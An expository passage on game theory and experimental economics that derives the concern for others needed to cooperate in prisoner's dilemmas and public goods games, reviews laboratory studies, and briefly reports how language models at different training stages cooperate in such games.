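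A player who cares only about the two players' total payoff should sometimes defect. In game G5 of Gächter and colleagues' experiment (T = 600, R = 500, P = 400, S = 180), two defectors receive 800 between them, while a cooperator and a defector receive 780. Such a player should therefore defect if they expect the other player to defect.

### How much concern cooperation requires

Most people presumably fall between these pure aims. Hashidate's formula, one's own payoff plus α times the other player's, puts three of them on one scale, with α = 0 for own gain, α = 1 for joint gain and α = −1 for relative advantage. Equality does not fit this formula because it depends on the size of the gap, not on who is ahead.

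If Ann expects the stranger to cooperate, cooperating gives each of them R, and defecting gives her T and him S. She does at least as well by cooperating when

R + αR ≥ T + αS, which means α ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

If she expects him to defect, cooperating gives her S and him T, and defecting gives each of them P. She does at least as well by cooperating when

S + αT ≥ P + αP, which means α ≥ (P − S) / (T − P).

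Each fraction is a price. The top is what Ann gives up by cooperating, and the bottom is what the stranger gains from it.

In G1 (600, 500, 200, 90), the thresholds are 100/410 = 0.24 against a cooperator and 110/400 = 0.28 against a defector. In G8 (800, 500, 400, 40), they are 300/460 = 0.65 and 360/400 = 0.90. Someone with α = 0.3 should therefore cooperate in G1 and defect in G8, whatever they expect the other player to do. So the students could have cooperated less in G8 even if each of them cared about the other player as much as in G1.

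In terms of the normalised gain and loss, the thresholds are g/(1 + ℓ) against a cooperator and ℓ/(1 + g) against a defector. When ℓ is larger than g, as in G8, the threshold against a defector is higher. A player whose α lies between the two thresholds then cooperates only if they expect the other to cooperate, so two such players are in a stag hunt. When g is larger, as in Ann's original game, the threshold against a cooperator is higher, and a player with α between the two cooperates only if they expect the other to defect. Two such players are in a game of Chicken, where each does best by doing the opposite of the other.

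The first threshold does not include P, and the second does not include R. A player who is certain the other will cooperate should therefore ignore P. Engel and Zhurakhovska found that cooperation falls as P rises, so some players must have thought the other player might defect, or the higher P must have changed what they expected or how much they cared.

S appears in both thresholds, with opposite effects. Gächter and colleagues' eight games form four pairs that differ only in S:

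| Pair | Change in S | α needed against a cooperator | α needed against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 to G2 | 90 to 20 | 0.24 to 0.21 | 0.28 to 0.45 |
| G3 to G4 | 90 to 20 | 0.73 to 0.63 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| G5 to G6 | 180 to 40 | 0.31 to 0.22 | 1.10 to 1.80 |
| G7 to G8 | 180 to 40 | 0.94 to 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.90 |

Lowering S reduces the payoff from cooperating with a defector. But it also means that defecting does more harm to a cooperator, which matters to anyone with a positive α. Some players may therefore start cooperating when S falls while others stop, so the small average effect of RISK in this experiment does not necessarily mean that people are indifferent to S.

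This is an inference from the formulas, not a result of the experiment. It is also limited, because a lower S favours cooperation only if Ann thinks the probability that the stranger will cooperate is greater than 1/(1 + α). With α = 0.5, that probability must be above two-thirds. The two effects could therefore cancel out only if a good number of players were both fairly generous and confident that the other player would cooperate. Gächter and colleagues asked participants what they expected, so they could check whether confident and doubtful players responded to S in opposite directions.

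### Does anyone actually transform a matrix?

The formulas work equally well if nobody transforms the payoffs and α is only a convenient description of what people choose. Kelley believed that people really do transform payoffs. Borden was less sure, and suggested that the distinction between the two matrices might be better understood as a heuristic for researchers. The given matrix is hard to observe separately from the transformed one. Kelley had asked 96 students to rate events in a relationship, first supposing that their partner had no preference and then supposing that the partner had a clear one. He took the first ratings as the given payoffs. Borden objected that having a partner without preferences is a different situation, with its own given payoffs.

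Yovetich and Rusbult (1994) tested whether people start from a selfish impulse and need a moment to set it aside. If they do, people in a hurry should behave more selfishly. In the experiment, 80 people chose how to respond to bad behaviour by a romantic partner, and those under time pressure chose more destructive responses. Chen, Chittam and Williamson (2024), in *Are there cross-cultural differences in the transformation of motivation process*, repeated the experiment with 328 students in the United States and Thailand. The students read 13 short descriptions of a partner behaving badly, such as raising their voice in an argument, and chose between a constructive and a destructive response to each. Those told to answer as quickly as possible chose 4.7 destructive responses on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. The researchers had expected a smaller effect in Thailand, where people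 might start from a less self-centred impulse, but found no difference between the countries.

The time pressure was mild, since the hurried students took 4.2 seconds per answer and the others 5.5. Hurried people may also just answer more carelessly. Random answers would produce 6.5 destructive choices out of 13, so carelessness would push the average in the same direction as selfishness.

In Yovetich and Rusbult's other study, people recalled a time when their partner had upset them, and reported both what they had considered doing and what they had done. Chen and colleagues also repeated this study, with 187 students. On a scale from 8 to 40, destructive responses averaged 17.8 for what the students had considered and 14.3 for what they had done. However, people may like to remember themselves as restrained.

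Neither study used a payoff matrix, and couples have a shared future that strangers in a laboratory lack. The evidence on timing is less clear in games. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis covering 5,232 people, calls the findings mixed on whether people cooperate faster than they defect. Timing may not be a decisive test anyway. Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues allow that a transformation can take almost no thought, and a generous habit could be as fast as a selfish impulse.

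### An explanation that could fit anything

A more serious objection is that the explanation is circular if researchers infer the effective matrix from a player's choice and then use it to explain the same choice. They would take cooperation as evidence that the player values the other's payoff and defection as evidence that the player doesn't, so no behaviour could count against the theory.

The inference is also ambiguous, because the α that cooperation implies depends on what the player expected the other player to do. In Charness and colleagues' game with the lowest R (T = 7, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1), a cooperator who expected cooperation must have had an α of at least (7 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 2, which means valuing a stranger's dollar at twice their own. A cooperator who expected defection needed an α of only (2 − 1)/(7 − 2) = 0.2, which means valuing it at a fifth of their own.

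An effective matrix also doesn't have to reflect concern for the other person. Van Lange, Rusbult and colleagues (1997), in *Willingness to Sacrifice in Close Relationships*, point out that giving way to a partner today may lead the partner to give way next week. People who sacrifice for this reason have revalued the immediate outcomes out of long-term self-interest.

The reply is to measure α in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. Psychologists do something close to this with social value orientation, the weights that a person tends to put on their own and others' outcomes. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, describe the usual tests, in which people divide points between themselves and another person. One item offers three divisions:

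- 500 points for oneself and 500 for the other person (the prosocial choice)
- 560 for oneself and 300 for the other (the individualistic choice)
- 490 for oneself and 90 for the other (the competitive choice)

A person is classified as prosocial, individualistic or competitive after making the corresponding choice in at least six of nine such items. The other person's decision does not affect these options, so the chooser does not need to guess what the other will do. If the formula with α describes the chooser, preferring the first division to the second requires α ≥ 60/200 = 0.30. Preferring the third to the second requires α ≤ −70/210 = −0.33, and individualists have values of α in between.

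This can be tested, because someone who makes the prosocial choice here due to an α of at least 0.30 should cooperate in G1 whatever they expect the other player to do. The item is too coarse to predict their choice in G8, where the thresholds are 0.65 and 0.90. It also can't show whether they want to increase joint gain or equality, since the first division is best for both. A newer test, the Slider Measure, has finer gradations and extra items that separate those two aims.

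### How well the measured orientation predicts cooperation

Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation and cooperation. The correlation was 0.39 when participants were unpaid and 0.23 when they were paid. Pletzer and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.32 across 39 studies with about 5,500 participants. A correlation of about 0.3 accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in cooperation, and one of 0.23 accounts for about a twentieth. These results support the theory in that a preference measured elsewhere predicts behaviour, but most of the variation must come from other things.

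Expectations are one of them. Across the studies that Pletzer and colleagues combined, people's cooperation correlated at 0.63 with the cooperation they expected from others. Prosocial people also expected more cooperation. In a statistical model where orientation affects expectations and expectations affect choices, 0.12 of orientation's total effect of 0.32 on choices ran through expectations. So even with an independent measure of orientation, some of the extra cooperation by prosocial people may come from optimism about others rather than directly from concern for them.

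Choices may instead have shaped expectations, as in Gächter and colleagues' experiments. Pletzer and colleagues think this unlikely, citing an earlier meta-analysis in which the correlation was the same whether experimenters asked about expectations before or after the choice. But people can decide what to do before they are asked what they expect, so their decision could still shape their answer.

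Individualistic and competitive people also cooperated more when they expected cooperation. The correlation was 0.58 for them and 0.68 for prosocial people, a difference that was not statistically significant. A purely selfish player would ignore such expectations in a one-shot game, but half of the ten studies in this comparison used repeated games, where even selfish players have reason to reciprocate. The classification may also explain part of the result, because people classed as "individualists" can have an α of 0.25, which is enough to make them cooperate in G1 with someone they expect to cooperate.

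The meta-analysis also gives some idea of the effect of measuring the preference in the same game researchers want to explain. Pletzer and colleagues left 15 older samples out of their main analysis because the experimenters had classified people by the goal they chose in the dilemma itself. Including these samples raised the difference in expected cooperation between prosocial people and the rest from 0.41 to 0.64 standard deviations.

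Independent measurement does not fully answer the objection. Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues hold that a person's orientation can change with the partner and the situation, which seems plausible. But if a researcher can assume a new α whenever a prediction fails, no result can refute the theory, so α must stay fixed across some set of games that the researcher names in advance.

### How selfish the players can afford to be

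The thresholds can also describe a game without any claim about the people who play it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) imagine that players sign a contract before the game. Each keeps a share s of their own reward and divides the rest equally among the other players. With n players, player *i* then receives

s × (own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards).

The symmetrical self-interest level, s*, is the largest share that players can keep while the contract still resolves the dilemma. The dilemma counts as resolved only if a combination of actions that maximises the total reward is dominant, meaning that each player does best by taking their part in it whatever the others do.

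Willis and colleagues' example is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, for which s* is 3/4. If each player keeps three quarters of their own payoff and gives the rest to the other, defecting on a cooperator brings 3/4 × 4 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector brings 1/4 × 4 = 1, the same as mutual defection. The players are therefore indifferent at s*, and cooperation becomes strictly better if they keep any less.

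With two players, each puts a weight of s on their own reward and 1 − s on the other's. That creates the same incentives as a welfare weight of

α = (1 − s)/s, or equivalently s = 1/(1 + α).

An s* of 3/4 therefore corresponds to α = 1/3, the value of both thresholds in this game. Where the thresholds differ, dominance requires α to reach the higher one. Players can keep up to 78% of their rewards in G1, 60% in Ann's game and 53% in G8.

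An older measure, the selfishness level, requires only that the best joint outcome be a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player gains by deviating alone. For mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, only the threshold against a cooperator matters, so by that standard the players of G8 could keep 61%. But if they keep 55%, which corresponds to α = 0.82, they are in a stag hunt, and two pessimists would both defect. Willis and colleagues require dominance because it makes cooperation the better choice regardless of what players believe about each other.

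They also stress that their measure does not rely on altruism. If two completely selfish players exchange a third of their rewards in Ann's game, each receives 3 for mutual cooperation and 3.33 for defecting on a cooperator, so they are still tempted to defect. If they exchange half, they will cooperate. Such a contract changes the given matrix, whereas concern for others changes only the effective one. Both can lead to the same choices, so cooperation under a contract is not evidence of kindness.

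The self-interest level can fall as a group grows even if cooperation requires no more concern for each other person. In one of Willis and colleagues' games for several players, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives the others 3, divided equally among them. The self-interest level falls from 3/4 with two players to 3/5 with three and 1/4 with ten. But in a larger group, the share of reward that each player gives away is divided among more people, so the weight on each other person's reward remains one third of the weight on one's own.

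## Public goods games with changed returns and group sizes

In Willis and colleagues' last example, a cooperator gives the others a fixed sum to divide, so adding players doesn't make cooperation a better bargain. In a public goods game it does. Each member of a group starts with some money, keeps part of it and puts the rest into a common pot. Every dollar in the pot pays m dollars to every member, including the one who contributed it. The number m is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. If Ann starts with an endowment z and contributes b, she earns

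z − b + m × (total contributions, including her own).

A public goods game with n members is a dilemma when m is between 1/n and 1. Ann gets back m from each dollar she contributes, so she loses 1 − m if m is below 1. The group receives mn in total, which is more than a dollar if m is above 1/n. In a group of four with m = 0.3, for example, Ann loses 70 cents for each dollar she contributes, and the other three get 30 cents each.

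Suppose Ann has a welfare weight of α. She does at least as well by contributing a dollar when

α × m(n − 1) ≥ 1 − m, which means α ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1)).

At m = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 in a group of four and 0.7/2.7 = 0.26 in a group of ten. At m = 0.75, it is 0.25/2.25 = 0.11 in a group of four and 0.25/6.75 = 0.04 in a group of ten.

In a one-shot or finitely repeated game, a self-interested player who understands the incentives should contribute nothing at any of these settings of m and n. A player who values the others' payoffs should respond to both. Ann also doesn't need to guess what the others will do, because each dollar she contributes costs her 1 − m regardless. What she expects them to give still matters if she dislikes inequality or wants to match their contributions.

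### Groups of four to a hundred

Large groups often bring low returns, as when a public park gets crowded, so comparing large and small groups mixes the effects of group size and return. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the two effects by giving groups of four and ten a return of either 0.3 or 0.75. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) extended the design to groups of 40 and 100. Players stayed in the same group for ten rounds in both experiments. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, calculated the average contributions from the original data. The table shows these averages as a percentage of the endowment, next to the welfare weight that contributing requires.

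| Return m | Group size n | α needed | Isaac and Walker | Isaac and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.78 | 13 | 18 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.26 | 29 | 26 |
| 0.30 | 40 | 0.06 | – | 44 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 0.02 | – | 40 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.11 | 50 | 43 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.04 | 46 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.009 | – | 39 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.003 | – | 38 |

At the low return (m = 0.3), contributions rose from 13% in groups of four to 29% in groups of ten. Isaac and Walker found no statistical support for an effect of group size alone, but the rise was significant when Nosenzo and colleagues retested their data. At the high return (m = 0.75), group size made no difference. Contributions did fall with crowding, where each member's return shrinks as the group grows. A dollar in the pot is worth $3 in total to a group of four with m = 0.75 and to a group of ten with m = 0.3, but the groups of four contributed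 50% and the groups of ten 29%.

This is roughly what one would expect if people differ in α. As the threshold falls from 0.78 to about 0.1, more people would find contributing worthwhile, but lowering it further would change few people's decisions. To test whether the return still mattered in large groups, Isaac and colleagues gave groups of 40 a return of 0.03, which raises the threshold to 0.83. Contributions then declined substantially over the ten rounds, as they do in small groups with a low return.

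But concern for others alone doesn't easily explain why people in the groups of 100 kept about 60% of their tokens when giving up 25 cents would have earned the others more than $74. The procedure explains part of this. Most of the 1,908 students in the 1994 experiments made their decisions on campus computers over several days, for extra course credit, and the software entered a contribution of zero for anyone who missed a round. In the groups of 100, 35–45% of students missed each of the later rounds, so those who did log on must have contributed roughly 60% of their tokens.

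### The same number from a selfish motive

Isaac and colleagues had a different explanation for the pattern. Perhaps Ann contributes in the hope that others will follow her example. If she contributes one token, she loses 1 − m, and every token from someone else earns her m. To break even, she needs the n − 1 others to contribute an average of

(1 − m) / (m(n − 1))

tokens each. This is exactly the α threshold. A selfish player who hopes to be copied therefore has the same reason to respond to the return and the group size as a player who cares about the others, and no sweep over m and n in a repeated game can tell them apart.

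There is no point in setting an example in the last round, yet 15–20% of the players in the groups of 100 still contributed everything in round ten, while 35–40% contributed nothing. Isaac and colleagues also had groups of ten play 40 or 60 rounds at m = 0.3, and contributions declined more slowly when more rounds remained. This suggests that some contributions were strategic, because if players were only learning that contributions lose money, the decline should depend only on how many rounds they had played. Isaac and colleagues ran only three of these long experiments, all with experienced players.

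### When larger groups contribute less

Nosenzo and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had missed an advantage of small groups because their smallest groups had four players. They had 364 students at the University of Nottingham play ten rounds in fixed groups. The last three columns give contributions as a percentage of the endowment.

| Return m | Group size n | α needed | First round | All rounds | Last round |
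|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.78 | 40 | 11 | 0.3 |
| 0.30 | 8 | 0.33 | 52 | 23 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.33 | 77 | 72 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.17 | 71 | 55 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.11 | 74 | 65 | 31 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0.05 | 77 | 49 | 19 |

At the low return, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four from the first round on, as before. At the high return, pairs contributed the most overall and groups of eight the least, which is the opposite of what the threshold predicts. All the high-return groups started at about the same level, but contributions declined faster in the larger ones. Nosenzo and colleagues mention two possible reasons, neither of which has to do with how much people value each other's money. Many people cooperate only while others do, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who doesn't. Members of a small group may also expect their own free-riding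 to influence the others more.

A player with a given α should make the same choice in both rows with a threshold of 0.33, but first-round contributions were 77% in the pairs and 52% in the groups of eight. A contributed token costs its owner a quarter of its value in the pairs and 70% in the groups of eight. People may care about the size of the sacrifice as well as its ratio to the benefit, or they may be more careless when a mistake costs little.

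Nosenzo and colleagues cite Zelmer's (2003) meta-analysis of 27 experiments, which finds a positive effect of group size, though only at the 10% significance level. One would expect a modest average effect if the effect is positive at low returns and zero or negative at high ones.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups will usually fail to provide a public good because each contribution makes so little difference to any one member. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested this in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* by connecting four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play together for cash. Over ten rounds, groups of 60 contributed 11.1% with a return of 0.02 and 20.2% with a return of 0.04. Groups of 100 contributed 13.4% and 22.8% at the same returns. Groups of eight with a return of 0.25 contributed 26.9%, not significantly more than the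 groups of 100 at 0.04.

Weimann and colleagues think people contribute when the benefit of mutual cooperation is obvious. They measure how obvious it is by m − 1/n, the distance between the actual return and the lowest return at which contributing helps the group. This distance is 0.01 both for 100 people with m = 0.02 and for 20 people with m = 0.06. These two games have quite different α thresholds (0.49 and 0.82) but had similar contributions (13.4% and 12.0%). Across all 13 combinations of return and group size in the connected laboratories, average contributions have a rank correlation of 0.94 with the distance and −0.85 with the α threshold, so both predict contributions well and the distance does somewhat better. But the distance describes the game and doesn't identify people's motives, since those who find the joint benefit obvious may value it for the group's sake or for their own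 share of it.

Doubling the return from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles what each other member receives from a contributed euro, but lowers the contributor's cost only from 98 to 96 cents. This small drop in cost can hardly explain why contributions nearly doubled. However, because these groups also played ten rounds together, members may still have contributed more in the hope that others would copy them.

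### Separating the cost from the benefit

In an ordinary public goods game, raising m lowers the net cost of contributing and increases the benefit to everyone else. *Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) varied the two effects independently by setting separate internal and external returns. The internal return is what a contributed token pays the contributor, and the external return is what it pays each other member.

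They gave 32 undergraduates at the Universities of Virginia and South Carolina ten decisions on one set of sheets. In each decision, students chose how many of 25 tokens to keep and how many to contribute. A kept token was worth 5 cents. The internal return was 2 or 4 cents, the external return ranged from 2 to 12 cents, and the group had two or four members. The students learned nothing about anyone else's choices before handing in the sheets, so they could not set an example or reciprocate. The roll of a ten-sided die then determined which decision was paid.

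Contributing a token costs 5 cents minus the internal return. The α threshold is this cost divided by the total benefit to the others. The table lists the ten decisions from the highest threshold to the lowest.

| Group size | Internal return (cents) | External return (cents) | Cost to giver (cents) | Total benefit to others (cents) | α needed | Mean tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
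| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.17 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 0.08 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.08 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 18 | 0.06 | 14.3 |

Contributions generally rise as the threshold falls, and they also respond to each of its parts. Raising the internal return from 2 to 4 cents increased contributions in all three possible comparisons. In groups of four, for example, contributions were 4.9 tokens when both returns were 2 cents, 10.7 when the internal return was raised to 4 cents, and 10.5 when the external return was instead raised to 6 cents. Contributions were also higher in larger groups in three of four comparisons.

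The response to the external return is the important result, because a selfish person should ignore that return, and so should someone who gets a "warm glow" from giving regardless of how much good it does. The response to the internal return is less informative. A higher internal return makes both giving and mistakes cheaper, so a warm-glow giver and a careless selfish player would both respond to it.

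### Estimating altruism and noise together

Concern for others cannot fully explain these data. A person who values others' money at a constant rate α should contribute all 25 tokens when α is above the threshold and none when it is below. Most of the students often contributed an amount in between. Goeree and colleagues therefore used a three-step model that combines altruism with noisy choice.

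The model first assigns a value to each contributed token. In cents, this is

w = internal return − 5 + α × (n − 1) × external return.

It then assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of contributing x tokens is

P(x) = exp(wx/μ) / [exp(0) + exp(w/μ) + exp(2w/μ) + … + exp(25w/μ)],

where μ measures the noise. If μ is very small, people nearly always choose the best option. If it is very large, they choose at random and contribute 12.5 tokens on average. Finally, a computer searches for the values of α and μ under which the 320 observed choices are most probable.

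The design makes it possible to estimate both altruism and noise. The external return affects w only through α, while the internal return affects w directly, so comparing their effects shows how much altruism is needed to produce a given difference. If only a common return m had varied, it would have been much harder to distinguish more altruism from more noise.

The best estimates were α = 0.10 and μ = 19, with standard errors of 0.01 and 3. An α of 0.10 means that the typical student would pay up to 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. One decision had two players, an internal return of 2 cents and an external return of 6 cents. In that decision, w = 2 − 5 + 0.10 × 6 = −2.4, so contributing loses 2.4 cents a token even after counting the benefit to the other person. The model still predicts an average contribution of 6.4 tokens because of noise, and the students contributed an average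 of 7.7.

In this model, noise produces most of the contributions, while altruism explains why they differ when the external return or the group size changes. The model predicts an average of 10.6 tokens across the ten decisions, and still predicts about 8.4 when α is set to zero and μ is left at 19. The noise term absorbs any motive that the model leaves out, so it doesn't measure only mistakes. The students' response to cost isn't necessarily noise either. If people differ in α, a lower cost will bring some of them over the threshold without anyone making an error.

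Goeree and colleagues also fitted a model with warm glow instead of altruism, and it did worse. When they included both, altruism remained significant (0.14) and warm glow did not (−0.10, with a standard error of 0.10). They then estimated a separate α for each student, leaving out three who never contributed. These estimates ranged from −0.50 to 0.45 and averaged 0.12. Most of the positive estimates were significant, but only one of the negative ones was. Students therefore varied widely around the average α of 0.10.

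The assumption that Ann values each extra dollar to others equally is also doubtful. In three pairs of decisions, a contribution cost the same and gave others the same total, but the money went to one person in one decision and was split among three in the other. The model predicts equal contributions within each pair. The students gave more when one person received the money, averaging 7.7 tokens against 4.9 in one pair, 11.7 against 10.7 in another, and 14.5 against 10.6 in the third. A version of the model in which Ann values each extra dollar less as others earn more fits these averages better. It also did better in a follow-up with 12 people and groups of up to 12, where the original model overestimated the effect of group size.

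### What the estimates leave open

The experiment is good evidence against three explanations. Selfish players with no noise in their choices would contribute nothing. Selfish players with noisy choices would ignore the external return, and so would people who care only about the act of giving. Players also could not have been reciprocating earlier behaviour, because there was none.

Students may have been reciprocating the contributions they expected from others. If they thought a higher external return would lead others to contribute more, and wanted to match them, their own contributions would rise with it even if they placed no value on the others' money. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and did not ask students what they expected. In Charness and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, people expected more cooperation when it paid more. A student who misread the external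 return as money for himself would also respond to it, although the decision sheets stated who would receive what.

The students saw all ten decisions together and revised 18% of their choices before handing them in. The contrast between the decisions may have influenced their choices, as it may have for the players who saw eight prisoner's dilemmas.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of concern for others is involved. Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed two classic public goods experiments to see how individuals reacted to others' contributions. They found support for a dislike of inequality and little for altruism, warm glow or reciprocity. Goeree and colleagues fitted an inequality model to their own data, but the estimate had the wrong sign, as if people liked others to be ahead of them. They suggest that inequality may matter more in bargaining, where the main issue is how to divide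 money. Another difference is that their students never learned who was ahead.

### Language models at different returns

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, ran a similar comparison with language models. They tested each of seven families of open-weight models at three stages of training: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; a version fine-tuned on example answers; and a version further trained on preferences or rewards. The families include OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1 with its Tülu-3-8B successors, and Mistral-7B with Zephyr. All the models have at most about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

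Copies of the same model played 200 rounds together. The models were told to maximise their long-run payoff and that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. In the public goods game, each player either contributed or did not, and m ranged from 0.8 to 0.4. In a three-player donation game, a player could pay a fixed cost to benefit the two others. Only the benefit changed, from 2.4 to 1.1 times the cost, which isolates the external return. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices when the models could see the last 40 rounds.

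| Training stage | Public goods, m = 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Donation, benefit 2.4 × cost | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60 | 59 | 57 | 57 | 54 | 53 | 54 | 54 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 43 | 39 | 35 | 34 | 16 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| Trained on preferences or rewards | 42 | 39 | 36 | 31 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The base models cooperated the most but barely reacted to the payoffs. With only two options, their rates of 53–60% are close to chance, so they are weak evidence of a cooperative disposition. The trained versions contributed about ten percentage points less as m fell from 0.8 to 0.4. In the donation game their cooperation fell by only about three points, which suggests they responded mainly to their own cost.

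This comparison is less clear because the two games cover different ranges of α thresholds. The threshold runs from 1/2.4 = 0.42 to 1/1.1 = 0.91 in the donation game, and from 0.13 to 0.75 in a three-player public goods game. A player with α = 0.35 would contribute to the public good at the two higher returns but not at the two lower ones, and would never donate in the donation game. The trained models could therefore have a modest concern for others that the donation game cannot detect. They could also have cooperated strategically, since many more rounds were likely to follow and the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff.

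Instructions can matter much more than the return. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten rounds in groups of three, with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9 (an m of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.97). Cooperation rose with the multiplier for all three models, in both English and Vietnamese. But the prompts also gave each model a cooperative or selfish personality, and the selfish ones contributed at most about 2% of the time, averaged over the multipliers. If cooperation rises only when the prompt asks for a cooperative character, we can infer little about what the model would do without that instruction.

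## Mapping one player across every two-by-two game

Changing the return in a public goods game changes how much a player loses by contributing, but as long as the game remains a dilemma, a selfish player should contribute nothing. In a two-player game, an experimenter can also vary the payoffs enough to change what a selfish player should do. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, although the rules and the two buttons stay the same.

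### Four games on one plane

Suppose R stays at 10 and P at 5 while T and S vary. If the stranger cooperates, a selfish Ann should defect when T is higher than R. If he defects, she should defect when S is lower than P. These two comparisons divide the S–T plane, with T on one axis and S on the other, into four regions.

| Game | Payoffs | g | ℓ | What a selfish player should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
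| Harmony game | R > T and S > P | negative | negative | Cooperate |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | negative | positive | The same as the other player |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | positive | negative | The opposite of the other player |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | positive | positive | Defect |

For example, T = 13 and S = 2 make a prisoner's dilemma. Lowering T to 8 makes it a stag hunt, and then raising S to 7 makes it a harmony game. Raising S first would instead make it a snowdrift game, also called Chicken, before lowering T makes it a harmony game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

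Rescaling can set R to 10 and P to 5 in any symmetric game where R is higher than P, so a large enough plane contains every such game.

### Five kinds of player

Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, covered part of the plane with 121 games, using whole values of T from 5 to 15 and of S from 0 to 10. At a fair in Barcelona, 541 people each played between 13 and 18 rounds, with a new partner and randomly chosen payoffs every round. Colours represented the two actions, and players' points earned them lottery tickets. People cooperated 29% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas, 40% in snowdrift games, 46% in stag hunts and 80% in harmony games.

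The researchers then used a clustering program to group people by their cooperation rates in the four regions. Five groups fitted the data best, and four of them roughly followed a simple rule.

| Type | People | Share | Cooperates when | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 161 | 30% | S ≥ T | no | no | no | only if S ≥ T |
| Pessimist | 113 | 21% | S > P | no | yes | no | yes |
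| Optimist | 110 | 20% | R > T | no | no | yes | yes |
| Trustful | 90 | 17% | always | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Undefined | 66 | 12% | no clear rule | about half the time | about half the time | about half the time | about half the time |

An experimenter who ran only a prisoner's dilemma would see the first three types defect and might call all of them selfish. In a stag hunt, the optimists would cooperate and the pessimists would defect, and in a snowdrift game they would do the reverse. But both types could have a welfare weight α of zero, meaning they don't care about the other player's payoff, and differ only in what they expect. Optimists do what a selfish person should do if the other player is certain to cooperate, and pessimists do what a selfish person should do if the other player is certain to defect.

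The envious type is the easiest to mistake for someone who hasn't understood the game. In a harmony game with T = 9 and S = 6, cooperating earns one point more whatever the other player does, but envious people still defect. A defector can never finish behind, whereas a lone cooperator would finish three points behind. Envious people cooperate only when S ≥ T, which is exactly what a player with α = −1, who cares about relative advantage, should do. So up to 30% of participants could fail a common-interest control because they are competitive. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues also mention lack of trust as a possible reason, and suggest that people may need help to recognise a win-win situation, which would be a failure of understanding.

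"Trustful" may be the wrong name for the people who cooperated almost everywhere on the grid. A selfish person who trusts a partner completely should defect in a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone can't explain their choices. Adding concern for the partner doesn't fully explain them either. When T = 15 and S = 9, cooperating with someone who is expected to cooperate requires an α of (15 − 10)/(10 − 9) = 5, which is implausibly high. Habit seems a more likely explanation at those payoffs, unless these people expected their partners to defect.

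Any one person's classification is uncertain because each player made only about 15 choices, three or four in each region, and saw the result of each round before playing the next. The groups themselves seem more reliable. The same five-group solution remained the best even after the researchers randomly removed up to 55% of the players, and no clear groups appeared when they shuffled choices between people. The researchers also report that pessimists are more risk-averse than optimists (0.73 against 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they measured risk aversion by counting cooperation in snowdrift games and defection in stag hunts. Those choices already distinguish the pessimist's rule from the optimist's, so the difference in risk aversion is not independent evidence.

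### From the prisoner's dilemma to no conflict at all

Every game on the S–T plane is symmetric, meaning that both players face the same payoffs. We can include asymmetric games and still have a finite list if we ignore the amounts and record only how each player ranks the four outcomes, from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best. Ann has 24 possible rankings and so does the stranger, which makes 576 combinations. Swapping the labels on Ann's two buttons, the stranger's, or both doesn't change the game, so each game is counted four times, and there are 576/4 = 144 distinct games.

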